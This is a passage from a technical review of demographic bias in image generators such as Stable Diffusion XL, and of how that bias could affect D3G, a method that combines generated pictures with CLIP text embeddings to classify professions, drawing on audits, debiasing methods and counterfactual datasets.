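Even with the right weights, D3G would help little if the generator didn't show each group as it appears in real photos of the profession. Generators can fail at this in three ways. A neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" may produce mostly one group. A prompt that names a group may produce someone from a different group. Pictures may also show the right group in a stereotyped or uniform way, for example if every female doctor is young, smiling and dressed like a nurse.

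Demographic prompts address the skewed default by specifying which group should appear, but they can't ensure that the generator follows the prompt or produces varied people. *Visualizing gamer identity through text-to-image AI*, a study of Chinese and US image generators, uses a similar distinction between representational bias (who appears in the pictures) and presentation bias (how they are portrayed).

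### Who appears when the prompt names no group

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used four generations of Stable Diffusion to generate 8,000 pictures covering 20 occupations, with five gender-neutral phrasings for each occupation. They compared the results with US workforce statistics. DeepFace, an automatic classifier, labeled 76.4% of the pictures as showing men.

| Generator | Men | White people | Women's shortfall against the workforce, all occupations | The same, for ten historically female occupations |
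|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 56.7% | 27.1 points | 41.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 57.1% | 27.6 points | 39.8 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 60.7% | 31.2 points | 45.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 62.0% | 20.4 points | 26.0 points |

Gupta and Brown give the average shortfall as 20 to 46 points, where 20 is the lowest average across all occupations and 46 is the highest average across historically female ones.

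Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), the generator in D3G, produced the largest share of men among the models Gupta and Brown tested. Women make up 92% of US hair stylists but only 31% of those SDXL generated. Gupta and Brown ran every model at 512 × 512 pixels, but Stability AI designed SDXL for 1024 × 1024, so its results may partly reflect the lower resolution.

SDXL's images skew toward men overall, but their gender balance also varies by profession, which would matter more to D3G. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, found that SDXL mostly draws nurses and secretaries as women, and doctors, managers and professors as men.

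Other generators have different defaults. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, gave three recent models 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, and generated 100 pictures for each. All three models showed too few Black people. Google's Imagen 4 Fast showed only 172 people whom an automatic classifier labelled Black, and too many White people compared with US census data. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo showed too few White people and too many Asian chief executives.

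The default gender balance also depends on the subject of the prompt. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Korada, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) reports that 22% of the people were men in a sample of faces generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 without naming an occupation. Gupta and Brown found 77% men with the same model when the prompts named occupations.

When generated portraits are skewed by both race and gender, some combinations of the two almost disappear. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a test in which 30 people categorised 100 portraits of a financial manager generated with Stable Diffusion 2.1. By majority vote, they judged that 96 of the portraits showed White people, 85 of them men. Only one of the other four showed a woman.

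If D3G used stereotyped pictures, they would repeat the stereotype in the text. The resulting bias toward "nurse" is strongest when every generated nurse is a woman and every generated doctor is a man. Using a separate prompt for each gender removes this bias.

Prompts that specify only race or age leave gender at the model's default. In the tests by Gupta and Brown, 96% to 97% of the engineers were men in every model. If adding a race to the prompt doesn't change that, D3G's set of seven pictures, one for each race, would show only men about three times out of four (0.96⁷ ≈ 0.75). A set with no women wouldn't help the classifier recognize female engineers.

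### Whether the generator draws the group in the prompt

SDXL usually generates a person of the gender named in the prompt. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* tested it on 83 occupations with prompts such as "a photo of a man who works as [occupation]". BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, classified the gender of each person. Its answer differed from the prompt in 2.35% of SDXL's pictures, compared with 5.54% for CoDi, another generator. When the prompt didn't specify a gender, the more common gender among SDXL's pictures of each occupation made up 83% of them on average. There were only ten pictures per occupation, so even a generator equally likely to produce men and women would average about 62% by chance.

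The error rates for men and women differed by 3.87 points, which implies about 4.3% for one gender and 0.4% for the other, though the published results don't show which is which. At the overall rate, the 20 gendered pictures that D3G needs for ten professions would include at least one wrong picture about 38% of the time. With one picture per gender, a single error makes the average doctor entirely male or entirely female and brings back half of the maximum pull, compared with a tenth when there are five pictures per gender.

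A test of a newer model gives a less favourable result. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate 12 pictures for each of 100 occupations. They scored the balance between k groups, where pᵢ is the share of group i:

balance = 1 − Σᵢ |pᵢ − 1/k| / [2(1 − 1/k)]

The score is 1 when all groups appear equally often and 0 when only one appears. Pictures from neutral prompts scored 0.167 for gender, equivalent to a split of 92 to 8. Fu and colleagues then named men and women in equal numbers of prompts, which should have given a score near 1. The score was 0.732, equivalent to 63 to 37. Either Stable Diffusion 3 often generated the wrong gender, or the classifier often mislabelled the pictures. The classifier was DeepFace, which Gupta and Brown also used. They checked it by hand on 50 pictures and agreed with it on 48, but that sample is too small to show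 whether it errs more for women than for men.

Evidence on race is just as hard to interpret. When Fu and colleagues named races in the prompts, the balance score rose from 0.193 to 0.444. It may have stayed low partly because the prompts named too few races. The score covers five races, but an example elsewhere in their paper lists only White, Asian and Black. If their prompts also named only those three, even a perfect generator would score 0.5. The earlier test is more encouraging, since the FairFace classifier agreed with the named race for 95 to 96% of generated faces, though it has the limits already noted.

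Published audits give almost no error rates for age. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, requested portraits of people in five age bands and used a vision-language model to reject those that missed the requested ancestry, age, gender or skin tone, but does not report how many it rejected. D3G uses nine age bands, which is more demanding, and its results would be difficult to check because FairFace's age labels are often wrong.

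Naming attributes together seems to work about as well as naming them one at a time. When Fu and colleagues named both gender and race, the balance was 0.690 for gender and 0.478 for race, close to the separate results. D3G could therefore probably use prompts such as "a photo of a Black female doctor", which its templates don't include, to keep race prompts from producing only men.

Some errors don't show up in these counts. The survey by Smith and colleagues describes pictures of people with White torsos and Black limbs, and pictures of a woman feeding a boy when the prompt asked for a boy feeding a woman. It also cites a generator whose content policy blocked a request to depict a person with bipolar disorder. If a generator blocks the prompt for a group, that group is missing from the average.

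### Asking for diversity without naming a group

Instead of listing demographic groups, a shorter prompt can ask the generator for diverse people. Raza, Powers and colleagues tested this in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) with five generators and five occupations: chief executive, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete. They generated ten pictures of each occupation with a neutral prompt and ten with an instruction to show diversity, and human annotators labelled the pictures.

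The table shows averages across the five occupations. The first number in each cell is for the neutral prompt, and the second is for the diversity prompt. The shares by race leave out people whom the annotators placed in other groups.

| Generator | Women | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 64% → 72% | 4% → 16% | 12% → 10% | 84% → 74% |
| Imagen 4.0 | 58% → 84% | 66% → 8% | 4% → 22% | 30% → 70% |
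| FLUX.1-dev | 57% → 60% | 76% → 42% | 4% → 35% | 20% → 23% |
| SDXL Turbo | 40% → 78% | 66% → 0% | 30% → 70% | 4% → 30% |
| Grok-2 | 40% → 82% | 68% → 8% | 10% → 44% | 22% → 48% |

FLUX.1-dev moved closest to an even mix. Three of the other models went from generating mostly White people to almost no White people, and from a roughly balanced or mostly male mix to about 80% women. Some single occupations had extreme results that the averages don't show. With the diversity prompt, every chief executive from Grok-2 and DALL·E 3 was a woman. Every nurse from SDXL Turbo, a faster version of D3G's generator, was Black, and every teacher was Asian.

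Such results could be worse for a class vector than White people in both professions. If the generated nurses are all Black and the teachers all Asian, a photo of an Asian nurse gets a higher score for "teacher" because of the person's race. The diversity prompt would have created a link between race and profession. With only ten pictures per condition, the exact percentages are unreliable, but a shift from all White to all Black is too large to be chance.

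Fu and colleagues also found that general instructions worked less well than naming the groups. Adding a request such as "Please avoid gender bias" raised the gender balance only to 0.292, equivalent to an 85-to-15 split between genders. This makes D3G's separate prompt for each group a sensible choice.

### Stereotypes and lookalikes

Naming a group in a prompt can also produce a stereotyped picture. *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025) summarises two studies of stereotypes in generated images. In the first, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023), Stable Diffusion exoticised people with darker skin and drew darker-skinned faces for the word "terrorist", and such stereotypes persisted despite attempts to prevent them. The second, a later study by Jha and colleagues, covered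 135 identity groups and found that historically marginalised groups had a stereotypical appearance even when the prompt asked for something else.

AlDahoul and colleagues found that SDXL makes people of the same race look alike, a related problem they call racial homogenisation. It mostly drew Middle Eastern men as bearded and brown-skinned, and Middle Eastern women as brown-skinned and in traditional attire. If the same happens in pictures of professions, "a photo of a Middle Eastern doctor" could show traditional clothes where a real photo would show a white coat. In Hickmon's test of D3G, 29% of the people were Middle Eastern according to FairFace's labels.

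Geradts generated portraits of people to test forensic face recognition and measured how alike their faces were. Each prompt described a person's ancestry, gender and age, with randomly chosen hair, build, skin tone and other details. Geradts then compared the portraits using a face recognition model and removed anyone too similar to someone else. This removed 70% of the West African candidates and 26% of the Northern European candidates from one generator, Z-Image-Turbo. The prompts already varied many visible features, so adding more detail doesn't guarantee distinct faces.

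Part of that difference could come from the face recognition model, since such models tend to rate non-White faces as more alike even in real photos. To check this, Geradts compared the generated faces with real ones from the same groups. Every generated group was more uniform than the real one, but the excess was about twice as large for non-White groups as for White groups. With a second generator, FLUX.2, faces were more alike overall, but the excess for non-White groups was only 1.1 times that for White groups. The extra uniformity of non-White groups therefore depends heavily on the generator.

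Mucher and colleagues measured uniformity with both CLIP embeddings and face embeddings. For each group, they took the average similarity among its pictures and subtracted the average similarity between those pictures and everyone else's. In all three generators, pictures labelled Black were the most alike. The prompts didn't name a race, so some of this similarity may arise because most of the pictures labelled Black came from a few places or surnames. The prompts also required a plain background and the style of an ID photo, so the results provide little evidence about clothes or workplaces.

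Skin tone also varied between generators. On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), people labelled Black averaged 31.5 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 in Flux Schnell and 50.1 in Imagen 4 Fast. A class vector built with Imagen would therefore mostly represent lighter-skinned Black people. Lighting and shadows affect these measurements, though the prompts kept the style of the portraits constant. Mucher and colleagues cite Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, who found that among the stigmatised identities they tested, prompts that named an ethnicity produced the least varied skin tones.

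Generated men and women differ in expression and apparent attractiveness. In 602 pictures of workers that Leppälampi and colleagues made in 2024, 67% of women and 28% of men smiled in those from DALL·E 3, as did 75% of women and 33% of men in those from Ideogram. They also describe the women as youthful. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports, from a qualitative review, that people generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 were uniform in age and that bodily exposure followed gendered patterns. In CLIP's embedding space, women's faces from prompts that didn't mention looks were closer to faces generated as attractive than to faces generated as unattractive, while men's were closer to the unattractive ones. A prompt for a female doctor may therefore produce a woman who looks younger and more glamorous than most female doctors.

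### Which stereotypes change the classification

If the generated pictures of every profession share one of these flaws equally, it cancels out and would not make D3G misclassify people. Women's smiles cancel out if they are equally frequent in every profession and each profession has the same share of women. Skin that is too light or faces that are too young also cancel out if the flaw is equally strong in every profession.

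A generated person's appearance matters only in features that differ between professions, such as clothing. Suppose the generator dresses male doctors in white coats and female doctors in nurses' uniforms. In the earlier example on a circle, an accurate generated female doctor at 47° put the boundary between doctors and nurses at 49.6°. If her uniform moves her embedding to 60°, among the nurses, the boundary moves to 51.3°. The classifier still recognises the real female doctors at 47°, but it now also labels nurses between 49.6° and 51.3° as doctors. If the generator instead makes her look like a typical male doctor, the boundary doesn't move far enough for the classifier to recognise the real women. An audit that checks only gender would count both pictures as correct.

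Uniformity has a different effect. It reduces the benefit of generating more pictures. If the deviations of n pictures from the true average of their group have correlation ρ, they reduce random error only as much as this number of independent pictures would:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Five pictures with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, but with a correlation of 0.4 they are equivalent to only 1.9. If the correlation differs between groups, the version of D3G that generates five pictures per prompt would represent some groups less reliably than others, even though each group has the same number of pictures. The standard version generates one picture per prompt, so it has no variety within a group, and how well it represents the group depends on whether the person pictured is close to the average real one.

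The audits don't establish how large these effects are for professions. Geradts and Mucher and colleagues used portraits in the style of passport and ID photos, but D3G's class vectors also depend on uniforms, tools and workplaces. A more relevant audit would generate images of male and female doctors and nurses, embed them with CLIP, and compare each set with real photos of people of the same gender and profession.

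### Corrections inside the generator

Researchers have developed ways to make image generators produce more balanced groups from neutral prompts. Three recent methods work without retraining the generator, and each intervenes at a different point.

*FairImagen* changes the embedding of the prompt before generation starts. Fu and colleagues first collect prompts that mention people of known groups, such as "a lady playing computer", and find the directions in which the groups' embeddings differ. They then choose a smaller set of directions, the columns of a matrix P, by minimising

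−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

The first term rewards keeping as much of the variation between prompts as possible, where Σ is the covariance matrix. The second penalises directions that still carry group information, where B holds the group directions and λ sets the weight given to fairness. Removing group information can make the generated people look too neutral, for example by making a man appear feminine, so the method adds back a random amount of one group's direction.

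SelfDebias, a method by Korada and colleagues, doesn't need a list of groups. It trains a small network to estimate a finished picture's CLIP embedding from the generator's internal activations, and uses these estimates to sort 2,000 generated pictures into clusters of similar ones. During later generation, SelfDebias adjusts the activations so that a batch of pictures spreads more evenly over the clusters.

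*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) assigns a target group to each picture. While the generator removes noise, the method estimates what the finished picture will look like and compares the estimate with phrases such as "a male person" and "a female person". It then adjusts the prompt's embedding to bring the picture closer to the target, with a penalty for moving away from the original prompt.

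All three improve the balance between groups, although they use different generators and measures. In the table, higher is better for *FairImagen*, and lower is better for the other two.

| Method | Generator | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FairImagen* | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.167 → 0.560 | 0.193 → 0.389 | – |
| SelfDebias | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.317 → 0.015 | 0.387 → 0.237 | 0.488 → 0.272 |
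| CLIP-guided denoising | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.85 → 0.26 | 0.63 → 0.15 | – |

*FairImagen* changed the gender split from the equivalent of 92/8 to 72/28, and SelfDebias changed it from 72/28 to 51/49. The SelfDebias split is for general pictures of faces; for doctors, a separate measure of gender imbalance fell from 0.78 to 0.18. Kim and colleagues tested six occupations, including doctors and nurses, with 100 pictures of each per run.

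None of these results shows more variety within a group. *FairImagen* reports group balance, match to the prompt and visual quality. The other two also report FID, which compares a collection of generated pictures with a reference collection and reflects variety. But FID is calculated across all the groups together, so it can improve when the groups become more balanced, even if the people within each still look alike. FID worsened from 72 to 87 when SelfDebias balanced gender, race and age together. With the method of Kim and colleagues, it improved from 259 to about 226 for gender and 229 for race.

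SelfDebias is the most likely of the three to increase variety within a group, because it spreads pictures over clusters that it finds in the pictures. In practice, several of its clusters mostly matched familiar groups, such as men, people with darker skin and people with Asian features. Kim and colleagues' method could reduce variety, because it moves each picture toward CLIP's embedding of the target group, and so possibly toward the faces that CLIP most strongly associates with that group. Its penalty also keeps pictures close to CLIP's text embedding of the profession, the same kind of embedding that D3G is supposed to correct.

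Balancing groups can also make a generator follow prompts less reliably. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* applied DeAR, a method for removing bias from CLIP, to SDXL. When prompts specified a gender, 45% of the resulting pictures showed the wrong one. The error rates for men and women differed by 89 percentage points, so the generator drew nearly everyone as the same gender. SPD, the paper's own method, reduced errors from 2.35% to 0.78%. With gender-neutral prompts, though, the more common gender still appeared in 79% of pictures, down from 83%.

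Such corrections would add little to D3G, because its prompts already name the groups. In tests by Fu and colleagues, naming groups in the prompts gave a better balance than *FairImagen* for both gender (0.732 against 0.560) and race (0.444 against 0.389). The corrections could still help with traits that the prompt leaves out, such as gender in D3G's race prompts, but adding "male" or "female" to the prompt is simpler.

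More variety within each group would be more useful. AlDahoul and colleagues report that models designed to be inclusive can reduce racial homogenisation, and fine-tuning a generator on real photos of the professions might do the same where such photos exist. D3G could also generate extra pictures and discard near-duplicates, as Geradts did. At the rejection rates for Z-Image-Turbo, keeping one West African face would take 3.3 attempts on average, compared with 1.4 for a Northern European face. That is practical for a few hundred pictures, but discarding near-duplicates only partly solves the problem. Even after Geradts removed them, face recognition models more often mistook two people for one in the groups where the generator had produced the most lookalikes.

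## When related models generate, filter and judge the images

Researchers who generate hundreds of pictures often use CLIP to discard the bad ones quickly. CLIP may already have influenced those pictures in two ways, because Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder, and the people who assembled training data for its early versions used CLIP to choose which web images to keep. In D3G, CLIP then classifies photos with the help of the generated pictures. If CLIP represents older women doctors poorly, the errors at each stage would tend to reinforce one another. The generator may have been trained on few pictures of these women and draw them badly, the filter may discard the good pictures, and the classifier may still mislabel photos of the real women.

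### Which links hold for D3G

One of SDXL's two text encoders is the text half of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the model that *D3G* uses as its classifier. The same network therefore encodes "a photo of a female doctor" for the generator and for the text part of the class vector. The classifier uses one vector for the whole phrase, while SDXL receives a vector for each word or part of a word, which can preserve details that the single vector loses. SDXL's other text encoder is a larger CLIP model trained on LAION-2B.

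CLIP is probably also linked to D3G's generator, SDXL, through the training data, though this link is less certain. CLIP-filtering computes the cosine similarity between each web image and its caption, and keeps the pair only if the similarity exceeds a threshold, which was 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024, *Who's in and who's out?*). The filter reduced about 50 billion pairs to fewer than 6 billion. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION data, but Stability AI has not published the training data for SDXL.

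Hong and colleagues audited what the standard CLIP filter removes from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, when it keeps the top 30%. The filter excluded data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and favoured data from Western countries. Some of these groups were already scarce before filtering, and the filter made the shortage worse. They inferred people's groups automatically from images and captions, and did not audit LAION, although LAION's curators filtered in much the same way.

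D3G doesn't screen its generated pictures, so none are wrongly discarded. CLIP doesn't judge the profession results either, because the correct answers come from *IdenProf*.

*D3G* acknowledges that the generated images probably come from a distribution similar to CLIP's own training data. In response, it cites Neural Priming, an earlier method that improved an image-text model's accuracy by reusing examples from the model's training data. That is a fair reply on accuracy. Reused training data can help a classifier if it contains the right examples, but examples of a neglected group are the most likely to be missing.

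### How bias in a text encoder reaches the pictures

*Bias Begets Bias* derives a limit on how different the pictures from two prompts can be. Let e(a) and e(b) be the embeddings of prompts a and b, T the length of the denoising process, and L the fastest rate at which the denoising step can change as the embedding moves. Then

KL(p_b‖p_a) ≤ T (L ‖e(b) − e(a)‖)²

where p_a and p_b are the distributions of pictures that the two prompts produce. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on the total variation distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap:

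TV(p_b, p_a) ≤ √(KL(p_b‖p_a) / 2)

If the embedding of "nurse" is close enough to that of "female nurse", the generator has to draw nearly the same pictures for both, and male nurses become rare. To separate this effect from that of skewed training data, the paper also trained a small diffusion model from scratch on balanced pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, but gave it biased prompt embeddings. Most of the nurses it drew were women and most of the philosophers were men, while the prompt "person" gave roughly equal numbers of each.

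Naming the group avoids this problem, but the inequality holds for any two prompts, including "female doctor" and "female nurse". If a text encoder places those two very close together, the pictures will be alike, and the generated doctor may do little to help tell doctors from nurses. The inequality guarantees similar pictures only when the embeddings are extremely close, so it shows how the error could arise but doesn't measure how often it does.

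### What a CLIP filter discards

*Bias Begets Bias* also measured how CLIP scores pictures of medical professionals. On the same set of images, pictures of men scored 0.02 higher than pictures of women for the prompt "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A generator that drew only male doctors and only female nurses would therefore score more than 5% higher than a balanced one.

Such a filter could remove the pictures that D3G needs to correct the classifier. In the earlier example on a circle, the accurate picture of a female doctor, at 47°, has a similarity of 0.68 to the text vector for "doctor", while the one drawn like a typical male doctor, at 25°, has 0.91. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would keep only the picture at 25°, which failed to correct the error.

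One remedy is to score each picture against both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keep the higher score. The overall score then stayed roughly constant whatever the mix of men and women. The rule can still be unfair if CLIP matches men to "male doctor" better than it matches women to "female doctor".

Using CLIP as the judge can also hide a loss of quality. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced the photos in a captioning dataset with Stable Diffusion pictures and trained ClipCap, a captioning model built on CLIP. Its CIDEr score, which measures how closely captions match ones that people wrote, fell from 105.0 to 84.6. Its CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a caption matches the picture, rose from 76.4 to 78.3. For a second captioning model, built without CLIP, CIDEr also fell but CLIPScore barely changed.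 Chen and colleagues suspect that CLIPScore rose for ClipCap because CLIP was involved in both generating and captioning the pictures.

### SocialCounterfactuals

Counterfactual images keep the scene and role the same and change only the person's apparent group. The largest collection is *SocialCounterfactuals* (2024), by Howard, Madasu and colleagues, who relied on CLIP for much of their quality control. They produced 54,080 captions by combining 260 occupations with six races, two genders and five physical characteristics, using two kinds of attribute at a time. Each race-and-gender set has 12 captions that differ only in the person described, such as "White male doctor" and "Latino female doctor".

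Stable Diffusion normally changes the whole picture when one word of the prompt changes. To prevent this, Howard and colleagues used Prompt-to-Prompt, a technique that shares the generator's attention maps between pictures for part of the denoising. These maps link words to regions of the picture, so sharing them keeps the layout similar. Since the right amount of sharing varies, they generated 100 candidates for every set with different amounts, about 5.4 million pictures in all, and applied three filters:

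1. CLIP had to give each picture a similarity of at least 0.2 to its caption, and pictures in the same set had to be similarly close to one another.
2. A separate image classifier removed sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures, between 0.9% and 2.7% of them.
3. CLIP had to detect the intended race, gender or physical characteristic in enough of a set's pictures, with cut-offs tuned to match human decisions on sampled sets.

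The final dataset has 170,832 image-text pairs, about 3% of the pictures generated. In a sample of 100 race-and-gender sets, 90.8% of the pictures matched their captions before the third filter and 97.5% afterwards. These figures don't measure how many good pictures the filter removed. Howard and colleagues kept or discarded whole sets, so they couldn't end up with fewer Black women than White men. But if CLIP has trouble detecting Latino women in an occupation, the filter can remove that occupation's sets for everyone, and the women who remain are those whose group CLIP detects easily.

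Howard and colleagues then searched the pictures of each occupation with neutral phrases such as "a construction worker" and measured MaxSkew in the top 12 results. All six models they tested showed skew, though CLIP and Meta's FLAVA showed the least. On the occupations they later used for testing, CLIP's MaxSkew averaged 1.02 for race and gender combined, so the most common of the 12 groups typically appeared almost three times as often as it should.

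That number needs careful interpretation, because 12 pictures drawn at random from 12 equally common groups would also average about 1.0. But CLIP isn't choosing at random, since it scored exactly zero for several occupations. A zero requires one picture from every group, which would happen by chance about once in 18,600 draws. A model that matched only the scene, regardless of race and gender, would tend to pick all 12 versions of one scene and so score zero every time. Results for single occupations are weaker evidence. For example, CLIP's top 12 pictures of doctors included no Black women, but a random draw would leave out any given group 35% of the time.

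For the training experiment, Howard and colleagues set aside the pictures of 20% of the occupations and fine-tuned CLIP on the rest. They tested it on the remaining occupations and on two sets of real photographs, VisoGender and PATA:

| Test pictures | MaxSkew before | MaxSkew after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, race and gender combined | 1.02 | 0.77 | 25% |
| Real, VisoGender | 0.269 | 0.219 | 19% |
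| Real, PATA | 0.323 | 0.283 | 12% |

The benefit extended to occupations outside the training set and to real photographs, though it was smaller on the photographs. A test on pictures from the same generator and CLIP filter would probably have overstated the benefit. Fine-tuning also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 59.25% to 55.38%. MaxSkew measures search results, so the experiment doesn't show whether CLIP became better at recognising women doctors.

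### Diffusion Perturbations

Lui, Chia and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision*, made a smaller dataset without a CLIP filter. They generated thousands of pictures of chefs, doctors, firefighters, mechanics and pilots with SDXL. They then used ViLT, a model that answers questions about images, to check whether each picture showed the right occupation and whether the person's limbs looked distorted. Other software traced the person's outline, and SDXL redrew everything inside it, once each as a Black, Caucasian, East Asian and Indian person. This technique, called inpainting, leaves the background unchanged.

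Lui and colleagues used the FairFace classifier to check the redrawn people, and kept a set only if it assigned the intended race to all four versions. They sampled 1,200 of these sets per occupation, or 24,000 pictures in total, and showed 4,000 of the pictures to crowdworkers. The workers found no obvious flaw in the person in 85.1% of cases and chose the intended race in 91.0%. Mechanics were least often judged free of obvious flaws, at 77.4%, and doctors had the lowest agreement on race, at 86.9%. Lui and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in quality between the racial groups.

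FLAVA and three CLIP models were tested on the pictures. With ten easy labels, such as "doctor" and "nurse", every model was right at least 92% of the time and race made little difference. With harder labels, such as "physician assistant" for doctors and "line cook" for chefs, the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP fell to 68.6%. Across all the models and occupations, accuracy was 6.09 points lower for pictures of Black people than for pictures labeled Caucasian, 3.21 points lower for East Asian people and 3.20 points lower for Indian people.

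The gaps were much larger for some individual occupations. The CLIP models were 10 to 24 points less accurate on Black doctors than on Caucasian doctors, and labelled them as physician assistants 34% more often. Two of the CLIP models, taken together, labelled Black chefs as line cooks about twice as often as Caucasian chefs. One exception was the CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, which was 12 points more accurate on Indian and East Asian doctors than on Caucasian ones.

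### Biased classifier or worse pictures?

If accuracy drops on pictures of Black doctors, the classifier may be treating the same evidence differently when the doctor is Black, or SDXL may be drawing Black doctors with less evidence of their job. The second explanation is plausible because inpainting replaces the person's clothes as well as the face. If SDXL leaves out the stethoscope more often when the prompt names a Black doctor, "physician assistant" becomes a more reasonable answer.

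People could settle this by naming the occupation in each redrawn picture without knowing the intended answer. Lui and colleagues asked crowdworkers about race and visible flaws but not occupation, and used ViLT to check occupation only in the original pictures, before inpainting. For each non-Caucasian group, they also examined 10 sets in which the classifier got only the Caucasian version right. The two versions looked similar in most of these sets, which suggests the classifier was at fault, but the sample is small and the researchers judged the similarity themselves.

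An unrelated encoder offers another check. If the pictures of one group lack evidence of the job, models with different training should also do worse on them. FLAVA comes close, since it learned from 70 million public image-text pairs, separately from CLIP. The CLIP models are poorer checks on one another, because OpenAI's CLIP filtered the LAION data behind the other two. To compare the models, Lui and colleagues calculated how much the probability of the right occupation varied among the four versions of each person:

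fairness score = 1 − median over all sets of the standard deviation of P(true occupation)

A score of 1 means that redrawing the person typically made no difference.

| Model | Chef | Doctor | Firefighter | Mechanic | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 0.999 | 0.728 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.973 |
| CLIP, LAION-400M data | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.946 | 0.791 | 0.747 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B data | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.931 | 0.798 | 0.749 |
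| CLIP, OpenAI data | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.955 | 0.816 | 0.859 |

FLAVA's predictions for chefs, mechanics and pilots hardly change with race, so the pictures probably show those jobs about equally well for each group. The variation in CLIP's predictions therefore probably reflects bias. But Lui and colleagues suggest that FLAVA may do well because its smaller vocabulary makes it less likely to confuse a chef with a "line cook". In that case, it could also miss a real difference between the pictures. FLAVA's predictions for doctors vary more than those of any CLIP model, so the pictures of doctors, the occupation with the largest reported gap, could still be worse for some groups.

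Real photographs are the most direct check, since a generator can't have caused a gap that also appears in them. Lui and colleagues checked them only briefly, looking at doctors in the training images of the LAION-2B model. They found the same pattern. More doctors who appeared Caucasian were classified as doctors, and more who appeared Black were classified as physician assistants. Bias in the classifier is therefore the more likely explanation for at least part of the gap, but the check doesn't show how large that part is.

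For a fuller comparison in medicine, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, generated 81,600 pictures of melanoma, balanced by sex, age and skin type, and tested three classifiers on these and on real images. For each classifier, the sex with the higher detection rate was the same on both kinds of image, but the gaps were smaller on the generated ones, at 1.1, 1.2 and 9.9 percentage points against 6.2, 8.8 and 15.7. For skin type, the gap for one classifier, MelaNet, was 13 points on generated images and 34 on real ones, and the skin type with the lowest detection rate also differed. A generated test set can therefore show which sex has the lower detection rate but misjudge the size of the gap, although small groups in the real data may have exaggerated some of its gaps.

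### Models that learn from generated data

Bias can also build up when models learn from the output of earlier models. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) built chains in which each image generator trained on pictures from the previous one, and each classifier trained on labels from the previous one. On CelebA, the generated pictures became useless for training within five generations, and the minority gender eventually disappeared from them. On the FairFace photos, even a chain of classifiers alone fell from 57% accuracy at predicting gender to chance within ten generations.

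Using real photographs for half of the training data greatly slowed the decline. In most of the datasets, so did selecting training examples to balance the groups. But this balancing did not make the FairFace classifiers fairer, because the first generator hadn't drawn people of the six non-White races well enough. D3G's balanced prompts have the same limitation.

One round of training on generated pictures has less predictable effects. Chen and colleagues trained new CLIP-type models on 2.8 million image-text pairs, replacing anywhere from none to all of the photos with Stable Diffusion pictures. As the share of generated pictures grew, the gap between men and women in one search test narrowed, the gap between age groups widened, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half of their comparisons showed no clear trend. Chen and colleagues suggest that the original photos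 may already have been as biased as the generated ones, and that blurred faces may have kept the models from learning some demographic features.

Repeated training produces a clearer pattern in language models. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports experiments with biographies of people in different occupations, in which demographic disparities grew well before the usual signs of decline appeared. They grew even while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was improving.

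D3G can't produce this kind of build-up by itself because it trains neither CLIP nor SDXL, so one batch of pictures doesn't affect the next. Any bias in the two models enters the class vector once, at a strength that depends on the text weight. A feedback loop would begin only if someone used D3G to label photos and then trained a new model on those labels.

When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, it appeared almost 100% accurate and equally fair to both groups, even as its real accuracy fell. A test of D3G that used another CLIP model to supply the correct professions could go wrong in the same way, by counting errors the two models share as correct answers.

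## Training a classifier on balanced synthetic images

Blending generated pictures into a class vector leaves the embeddings of photos unchanged, but training on generated pictures can change them. The network sees each picture with its correct label, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. If men make up half of the blond people in the training set and half of everyone else, gender gives no clue to hair colour, and the network gains nothing by relying on it. In symbols, a balanced training set satisfies

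P(Y | B) = P(Y)

where Y is the class and B is the group.

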